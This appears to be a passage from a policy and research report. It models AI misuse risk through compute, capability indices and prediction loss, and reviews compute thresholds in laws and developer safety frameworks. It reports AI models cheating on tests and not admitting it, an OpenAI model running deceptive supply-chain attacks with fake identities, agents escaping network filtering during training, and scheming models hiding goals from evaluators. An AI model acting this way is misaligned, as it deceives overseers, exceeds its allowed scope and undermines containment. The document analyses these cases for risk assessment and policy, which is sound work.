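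None of these tests covers a whole attack in a form that other researchers can repeat, and there are almost no real cases to check an estimate against. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a numerical limit for biology. Experts could still estimate each stage of a biological attack, as they have for cyberattacks, but a mistaken estimate might go uncorrected for much longer.

### Honesty and capability

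Success probabilities at least tend to rise with capability. Research on propensities gives less reason to expect a steady relation in either direction.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and training compute. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both, and the researchers worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. In a risk model, an analyst could use such a correlation to predict the safety score from either index. But a safety benchmark can correlate with capability because capability is what it actually measures. A test of truthfulness, for instance, may reward a model for knowing more facts.

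The MASK benchmark, which Ren and other researchers published in 2025, measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. It treats the model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, then uses prompts that pressure the model to answer differently. A false answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts those beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. An index based on compute or general capability would have predicted their accuracy well but their honesty poorly.

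Both studies predate the models of 2026, which developers train much more heavily to act as agents. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI asked afterwards, models often failed to admit cheating.

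### Why GPT-6 Astra looks both better and worse

In September 2026, AISI published a test in which misbehaviour seemed to rise with capability. AISI placed OpenAI models in a simulation and recorded whether they went beyond their task to carry out supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

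OpenAI concluded the opposite, that Astra is better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and a simulation of the coding tasks OpenAI staff give to models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
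| OpenAI: went beyond its scope on a hard or impossible task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in the coding simulation | 73 | 34 |

The last row comes from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. The post lists 54,218 tasks for Astra, so the model received a serious flag in about 0.06% of them. Its rate in AISI's simulation was more than 400 times as high. Both figures could be accurate, because the coding tasks represent ordinary work while AISI's simulation offered an opportunity for a particular attack. No single number describes Astra's propensity to misbehave, and even its rank relative to Sol depends on the situation.

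Capability could explain much of AISI's result. The rate at which a model completes attacks is its attempt rate multiplied by its success rate. If Astra and Sol had attempted attacks equally often, Astra would have needed 4.6 times Sol's success rate to produce the gap. Irregular found that Astra's success rate was 4.5 times Sol's on FrontierCyber's easy tasks and twice Sol's on the medium tasks. Greater skill might therefore account for nearly all of the gap, judging by the easy tasks, or about half of it on a logarithmic scale, judging by the medium ones. The match with the easy tasks may be a coincidence, because AISI's attacks also required deceiving people. AISI says that Astra also carried out several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than Sol, which suggests that it made more attempts.

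Training is the most likely explanation for OpenAI's results. OpenAI says it changed the pre-training data and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. It built the scope test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that incident may also have influenced the training. If so, the 0.0% result would show that the training worked in situations like that one, but not how far the improvement extends. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its results show. AISI has the same concern about its own test, because Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated.

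Safeguards outside the model explain less of AISI's gap, because AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters that would normally block this sort of activity. The 29.2% therefore reflects the model's behaviour without protection that most customers would have.

The instructions also mattered. In AISI's July tests, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while it had live internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI identified the lack of explicit instructions on internet use as a possible cause. For the later test, AISI also tried instructions stating that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. With these instructions, Astra still completed some attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally.

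Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. If the reply had been a refusal, Astra might have seemed more careful than the other two. Its tendency to ask is a real difference in behaviour, but whether asking prevents harm depends on the answer it gets.

### Why propensities don't follow a steady curve

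AISI's three results rise in the order OpenAI released the models. This is weak evidence of a trend, because three unrelated numbers would appear in rising order one time in six. OpenAI's results for Sol and Astra show the opposite pattern. Different behaviours can also follow different trends, as deception and direct misalignment did in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*.

Nearly every change developers make to a new model is meant to raise its capability. They also try to reduce misbehaviour, and they change their training when they discover a new kind. Fitting a curve to past misbehaviour therefore means predicting how well a company will correct known problems. The misbehaviour that remains also depends on the model's history, since a model can pick up a trait from a teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. Capability still matters, because a more capable model can do more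 damage when it misbehaves and may find opportunities that a weaker one would miss.

The two kinds of parameter can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model attempts an unwanted attack half as often as its predecessor, but the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 2% to 13%, as it would with ten times the training compute in the running example. The number of successful attacks per opportunity more than triples, even though the developer can truthfully call the new model better behaved.

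### Which parameters need their own measurement

How much an analyst can rely on a general index depends on how steep the curve is. A small error e in C changes p by about

b × p × (1 − p) × e

The error matters little if b is small, or if p is close to its upper or lower limit. For malware development, misplacing a model by one puzzle changes the success probability by about 3 percentage points on Group B's estimates and about 11 on Group A's.

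A general index is probably good enough for tasks such as writing phishing emails, which require skills that almost all leading models already have. It can also provide a first estimate for an untested model. For breaking into networks, the difference between an implied 3% and 18% for the same model is too large to ignore, so the analyst needs tests that match the attack's length and type. For biology, the analyst needs separate evidence for each stage, including trials in which people do harmless laboratory work with and without AI.

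| Risk parameter | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Success at common tasks that need only general skills | A general capability index, with occasional checks |
| Success at long or specialised cyberattacks | Domain tests with a realistic budget and defences |
| Success at a biological attack | Each stage separately, including design tools and practical work |
| Number of attackers and damage per attack | Crime data and expert estimates, since no model test supplies them |
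| Propensity to misbehave, and failure rate of safeguards | Each new model, in several situations |

Directly measuring propensities requires large samples. If a model misbehaves seriously in 0.06% of ordinary tasks, as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, a test with 1,000 tasks has a better than even chance of finding no cases. An evaluator would need about 5,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. AISI instead builds situations that invite misbehaviour, which takes far fewer runs, but the analyst then has to estimate how often such situations arise in real use.

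## How laws and developers' safety frameworks use each index

Laws and company policies rarely require anyone to estimate probabilities like these. Legislators mostly use training compute to decide which developers have duties, and developers mostly use tested capability to decide which safeguards a model needs. Both use thresholds, so much of the dispute is about where to set them rather than how much risk a given model poses.

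### Where legislators draw the line

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had been trained with that much compute. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 essay from the Center for Data Innovation. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, but legislators continued to use its threshold.

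California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act originally added a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and the definition in Illinois' SB 315 matches California's.

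Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities equivalent. Training compute therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, and the case depends on the model's capabilities.

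Two bills in Congress would write a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into federal law. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. The other, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

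| Law or bill | Line | Who has the strictest duties | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of any model above it, unless they rebut the presumption | The European Commission can amend it |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Annual reassessment only |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A Commerce Department official can raise it but not lower it |
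| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Every developer above it | Congress must approve any change |

As training budgets grow, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027. By 2030 there would be more than 200, so the number would double about every 13 months. The Center considers this a failure because the threshold was supposed to capture a handful of systems. That criticism is fair if "frontier" means the few best models of the day. If legislators want to cover every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the count isn't evidence against the threshold, because all 200 might be capable of that.

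The essay favours the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones instead of using a fixed figure. A relative definition keeps the number of models under the stricter rules small, but being in that group no longer corresponds to a level of risk. In the running example, a model with C = 160 has a success probability of 13% whether its best rival scores 165 or 200. As its rivals improved, the model could stop being subject to the stricter rules, although it would be just as useful to an attacker unless defences had improved too.

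### What the FRONTIER Act measures

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by compute alone, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill's obligations as depending on what a system can do. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. The definition does not mention compute used to train a teacher model, so a student distilled from a frontier model would fall outside it if the student's own total stayed below the threshold.

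Every developer above the threshold would have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The top tier, which *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates at roughly five companies, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment.

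An earlier draft of the bill set its tiers by revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any duties. The bill now gives such a laboratory the basic duties, but the laboratory still wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending.

Once compute has brought a developer within the law, the bill's requirements concern capability and risk. The safety framework must set thresholds for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. For the largest developers, the verification organisation must assess whether safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. That comparison requires the kind of estimate that a quantitative risk model produces, which a compute total cannot provide.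 The bill leaves the choice of benchmarks and methods to the verification organisations, subject to approval.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This excludes harm that accumulates from many smaller crimes. In the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, ransomware attacks on large companies cost an additional $12 billion a year, but none of the 3,000 successful attacks would qualify, because each costs $4 million.

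The official in charge would review the compute threshold at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill doesn't allow the official to do so. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then after two years a training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would match one of 10^26 FLOP today, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

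LegiScan's tracking page *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November. If the bill passes, it will override the state laws on the same subjects, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

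### Anthropic's draft bill and the objection to 10^25

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

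Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill aimed to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, based on evidence from an independent evaluator. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes his statement and rejects it, mainly because the draft would override state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard.

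David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected instead to the draft's compute threshold, which classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He argued that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he warned that it could impose costs on smaller developers, and said it was about one hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models.

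If the figure is right, the threshold is low for today's models. In the running example, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a 0.3% probability of success, and one trained with 10^27 has a 13% probability. But at the sixfold annual rate, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match today's 10^27 model after about two and a half years, and at the threefold rate after about four. Congress rarely revises a law that often, so there is a case for setting the threshold well below the current frontier.

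Sacks's concern about costs depends less on the compute threshold than on which developers the law covers. In June 2026, Anthropic published the ideas behind the draft as its Advanced AI Framework, which attaches the risks to a "Covered Developer" as well as a covered model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft keeps that condition, a start-up below both amounts would have no duties, however much compute it used and even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

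### From compute multiples to capability thresholds

State laws leave developers to set most of the capability thresholds themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Those frameworks once used compute too, but to schedule tests rather than to determine who had legal duties.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. In the running example, a success probability of 2% could rise to about 4% between tests under OpenAI's rule, 6%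 under Anthropic's and 9% under Google DeepMind's.

For this purpose, a developer needed to know only that the probability was unlikely to have changed much since the last test, not what it was. The main weakness was that some improvements add capability but very little compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. As the later stages of training became more productive, compute multiples became a less reliable signal that a new test was due.

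The thresholds that now trigger safeguards describe capabilities or their consequences. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording for cyberattacks:

| Developer | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
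| Anthropic | None since February 2026, when the company dropped a category it had never fully defined |

OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. Because neither threshold specifies a test or a score, company staff have to judge whether the evidence fits the description.

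Developers often find it difficult to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI applied its High biological safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic adds that many models already give significant help on a literal reading of the higher threshold, but it considers that reading beside the point and expects to revise the wording.

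Replacing compute with capability has therefore brought developers' thresholds closer to the hazard, but it has made them harder to apply and hasn't given analysts an index. An analyst who learns that a model has reached OpenAI's High level knows only that the company thinks some risk parameter has passed an unspecified value, which isn't enough to fit a curve. Anterola and colleagues want companies to agree on a common minimum that outsiders can measure, such as whether a model can complete the whole of AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones.

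### A break in the trend as a sign of automated research

The three companies also have thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing better ones. Here, the wording is closer to a measurement, because each threshold refers to a rate of progress:

- Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation could plausibly account for much of the increase.
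- OpenAI's threshold is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Google DeepMind's threshold is progress that is substantially faster than in the past because of AI.

Anthropic still uses effective compute to explain its threshold. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, effective compute would grow ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would raise that to 81-fold.

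Anterola and colleagues propose a test that fits all three thresholds. A developer meets it if its models improve at five times their earlier rate for at least three months. This agrees with Anthropic's doubling if the doubling lasts a year, because two years' worth of progress in one year and fifteen months' worth in three months both put a developer 12 months ahead of the trend.

To measure progress, they use a capability index such as the ECI. The rate of improvement between two of a company's leading models is

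r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

where C is the index score and t the release date in years. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least 5r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline rate r₀ comes from a fixed period, such as 2024. If analysts kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with r, and the test might never detect it.

Claude Mythos Preview provides a worked example. Its system card includes scores on a version of the ECI that Anthropic calculates from its own selection of benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues took approximate values from the card. Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 just under a year later, so the baseline rate is

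r₀ = (138 − 122) / (357/365) ≈ 16.4 points a year

Mythos Preview scored 161. Its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out only two months earlier, so they compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 about four months before:

r = (161 − 145) / (134/365) ≈ 43.6 points a year

That is 2.7 times the baseline, well short of the fivefold threshold, which would have required a score of about 175. Mythos Preview still put Anthropic roughly seven months ahead of its earlier trend. The rate of improvement also exceeded the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, but only over four months and without evidence that automation was the cause.

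The test measures acceleration, so it gives little warning of misuse. In the running example, a gain of 16 points raises the success probability from 2% to 33%. A model could comfortably pass the test and still make some attacks many times more likely to succeed.

Finding the cause of an acceleration requires information about compute. In the running example, a company that used ten times as much training compute for its new model would gain 10 of those 16 points from scale alone, and only the other 6 could come from faster research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for such jumps in compute, but argue that rapid progress may justify more safety measures whatever caused it, since defenders would have less time to adapt.

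A developer could also make its progress appear slower by delaying a release, because outsiders usually know only the release date. Scores can also change with the token budget or the harness, which is the software around a model. If evaluators adopted a better harness only for the newest model, they could mistake its effect for faster research. The test always detects acceleration late, because a model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help. Anterola and colleagues therefore regard their threshold as a minimum that companies should find easy to accept.

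### Proposals to limit capability directly

In November 2026, the leaders of two companies proposed using capability to limit development itself. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress for a rule that could block companies from training or using a model if its capabilities exceeded set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

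To limit training by capability, developers need a measurement they can take while a model is training. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a defined milestone.

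Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout pre-training without a harness or a set of tasks, and unlike a compute total, it reflects improvements in data and methods. But the result depends on the text and how a model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on a common procedure. Perplexity also doesn't capture most of what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add, which is presumably one reason Pachocki would combine it with other measurements.

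### Objections to a filter and objections to an index

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, gives a practical reason to use it that way. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be too expensive for start-ups and mostly pointless, while a compute threshold limits the tests to developers who can afford a huge training run. The essay considers the alternatives worse. For example, the number of users is known only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

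The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would account for small models that are as capable as large ones. But regulators would still need a way to decide which models to test, and Transformer's essay proposes using compute for that.

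Other critics object to particular ways of using compute. Hooker calls fixed thresholds short-sighted, which is an argument for adjusting them over time. The California report advises against using compute alone, and most of these laws and bills already combine it with revenue, capability tests or both.

Some of the common objections affect only a legal threshold, while others are more damaging to a risk index:

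| Objection | Compute as a filter | Compute as an index of a risk parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The line is arbitrary | Applies | Doesn't apply, because an index has no line |
| Too many models will cross it, and small developers will bear the cost | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Models with the same compute differ in capability | Matters mainly near the line | Affects every estimate |
| Training becomes more efficient | Matters once dangerous models fall below the line | Makes every estimate out of date |
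| Distilled models inherit capability | Applies | Applies |
| Extra inference compute adds capability | Matters if it makes models below the line dangerous | Affects every estimate |
| Compute doesn't reflect how many people use a model | Applies, unless the law also considers use | Doesn't apply if the number of attempts is a separate parameter |

Regulators can compensate for many errors in a filter by leaving a margin, but an analyst estimating a probability cannot. Suppose regulators want to examine every model with C = 160 or more in year 0 of the running example. An average developer needs 10^27 FLOP to reach that score, while a very efficient one, 8 points above average, needs only about 1.6 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches both, though it also leads to some unnecessary tests.

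Distilled models are harder for a compute filter to catch. The student in the running example reached C = 145 with 10^24 FLOP of its own training, whereas an average model would have needed about 3 × 10^25. To catch students like this one, regulators would have to lower the threshold so far that it also covered many harmless models.

A law can regulate the developer instead of the model. A large company would then have duties for everything it builds, including small models distilled from its larger ones, and auditors can check revenue and spending more easily than FLOP. The tiers in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly do this. But the FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, so a distilled model below 10^26 FLOP could fall outside it. Rules based on company size also miss small groups that fine-tune open-weight models. And a company's revenue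 has no fixed relation to what its models can do, so a risk model can't use it as an index.

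## Using compute before training and capability after it

A risk model can use training compute as its index before a training run and measured capability after it. The run can last months, and a partly trained model can do harm before the run ends.

### An incident during training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the network filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet. Its task was to find information about a person from biographical clues. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company had tightened its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the September incident was the first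 unauthorised internet access it had disclosed since announcing those changes.

A test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent this, and a compute total would have given no information about it. The relevant risk parameters were the rate at which the partly trained model tried to leave its environment and the probability that an attempt would succeed. OpenAI had in effect set that probability to zero. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that its safety case for the run "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

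A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because AI systems show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments.

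The September run already had a safety case, so requiring one would not have been enough. A quantitative risk model would have replaced the assumption of perfect containment with a probability. For instance, if agents make 1,000 attempts during a run, filtering that stops 99.9% of them will let about one through.

### How well developers can forecast capability

Developers can forecast prediction loss much better than success at tasks. To forecast loss, they train several small models, fit a smooth curve to the losses and extend it to the size they plan to train. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

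Testing small models gives less information about hard tasks because the models almost never succeed at them. In the running example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a success probability of 0.04%, so testers would need about 2,700 attempts to expect one success.

Schaeffer and colleagues described another problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to both the correct option and the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the correct option from 10% to 20%, but also raises one wrong option from 8% to 25%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option more probability. To forecast the score, a developer also has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options, which change much less regularly with scale.

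*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the published scores of about 100 existing models instead of training small ones. It found that a few underlying dimensions of capability explained most of the differences in scores, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. These findings support using a capability index, but the method requires scores for the model in question, so it can't replace a forecast made before training.

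Later studies disagree about how reliable forecasts from small runs are. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues predicted loss from model and data size, and then task scores from loss. Using small models that took 1% of the compute of the two target models, they predicted both targets' accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks to within 2 percentage points. But Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

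Forecasts for a company's next frontier model can be much less accurate, because the company changes its methods as well as its scale. For example, extending Anthropic's earlier trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a predicted score of 151 for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in the figures Anterola and colleagues collected. In the running example, a 10-point error multiplies the odds of success by 7.4. Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, so the typical error is probably smaller.

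The average trend is easier to estimate than an individual model's position. The results of Ho and colleagues imply growth of about 13 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 16, so uncertainty about the trend adds at most about 3 points of error to a one-year forecast.

### Prediction loss as a third index

Developers can also measure loss while a model is training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Jakub Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity, reports the company's own log-perplexities (average losses per token) on its internal code.

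| Log-perplexity | Model | Capability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | A later, unnamed model | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | Unknown |

Loss belongs between training compute and capability in the chain of equations, since it captures part of the time trend γt and the residual u. But Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss, and that he doesn't know which will appear in the next range of loss. So even an analyst who forecasts the loss perfectly still doesn't know how likely a particular attack is to succeed.

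Gains after pre-training can be large, and loss does not measure them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's graph, despite being almost three years apart. Ho and colleagues place even GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, about 25 ECI points (1.05 of their units) above GPT-4. In the running example, 25 points would raise a success probability from 2% to 75%, while an index based on loss would barely change.

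Developers can make their loss figures comparable if they cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split into the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other companies might report bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text rather than per token.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from the company's private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date for one. For now, loss is most useful to a developer comparing its own successive models and adjusting the forecast for a run in progress.

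### Tests on intermediate checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. Evaluators can test it like any other model, although a checkpoint from pre-training usually needs some fine-tuning before it can follow instructions. The checkpoint's score shows what the model can do at that point and improves the forecast for the finished model.

Suppose a checkpoint in the running example scores 155 halfway through the run, after 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the compute adds 3 points on average, so the forecast for the end of the run is 158. This forecast works only while the training method stays the same. A short stage of reinforcement learning can add far more capability than you would predict from its compute, so developers should schedule tests during that stage by the model's progress instead of by FLOP.

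Scores can also jump between neighbouring checkpoints. Bhagia and colleagues found that the tasks with the most variation between checkpoints were also the hardest to forecast. An evaluator can therefore use this variation to estimate how much to trust a single result.

Checkpoints may also reveal propensities that the finished model hides. The LessWrong post *we need 3rd party training run assessments* considers a scheming model, which secretly pursues an ambitious goal of its own. According to the post, such a model can escape detection only if it is good at acting covertly and evaluators can't read its reasoning. An early checkpoint might have the goal but not yet the skill to hide it, so testing only the final version could miss the best opportunity to find it. The post concedes that scheming could also emerge in a form that no test would detect at any stage. It argues only that checkpoints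 could reveal scheming, and establishing how often they do would require experiments.

### Building the combined index

The combined index treats a model's capability, C, as uncertain and uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate as evidence arrives. Before training, compute, date and developer give a prior distribution, which is the range of values the analyst considers plausible and how likely each is. Its mean is

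m = α + β log10 F + γt + d

where d is the average advantage of that developer's models, in points. The model in the running example uses 10^26 FLOP in year 0 and comes from an average developer, so m = 150.

The prior also needs a standard deviation, s. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which corresponds to 16 points in the running example. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so s is about 6.

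Uncertainty about the inputs barely changes this. If an outsider's 90% range for F spans a factor of six, as it might for a model like GPT-4, s rises from 6 to about 6.5. Forecasting a year ahead raises s by a similar amount if the annual gain at constant compute lies between 2 and 12 points.

After training, testers measure a score y with a standard error e. The weight on the score is

w = s² / (s² + e²)

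and the updated, or posterior, distribution has

mean = m + w(y − m), standard deviation = s√(1 − w)

Suppose the finished model scores 158 with a standard error of 3. Then

w = 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8

mean = 150 + 0.8 × 8 = 156.4

standard deviation = 6 × √0.2 ≈ 2.7

The score's variance is a quarter of the forecast's, so the score gets four times the weight. The first link, logit p = a + bC, then converts each value of C into a success probability. The table also includes the halfway checkpoint, assuming its forecast of 158 has a standard error of 4.

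| Evidence | Mean of C | Standard deviation | Central p | 90% range for p | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, date and developer | 150 | 6.0 | 2% | 0.3–13% | 4% |
| The same plus the halfway checkpoint | 155.5 | 3.3 | 6% | 2–16% | 7% |
| The same plus the final score, without the checkpoint | 156.4 | 2.7 | 7% | 3–15% | 8% |
| Final score alone | 158 | 3.0 | 9% | 4–21% | 10% |

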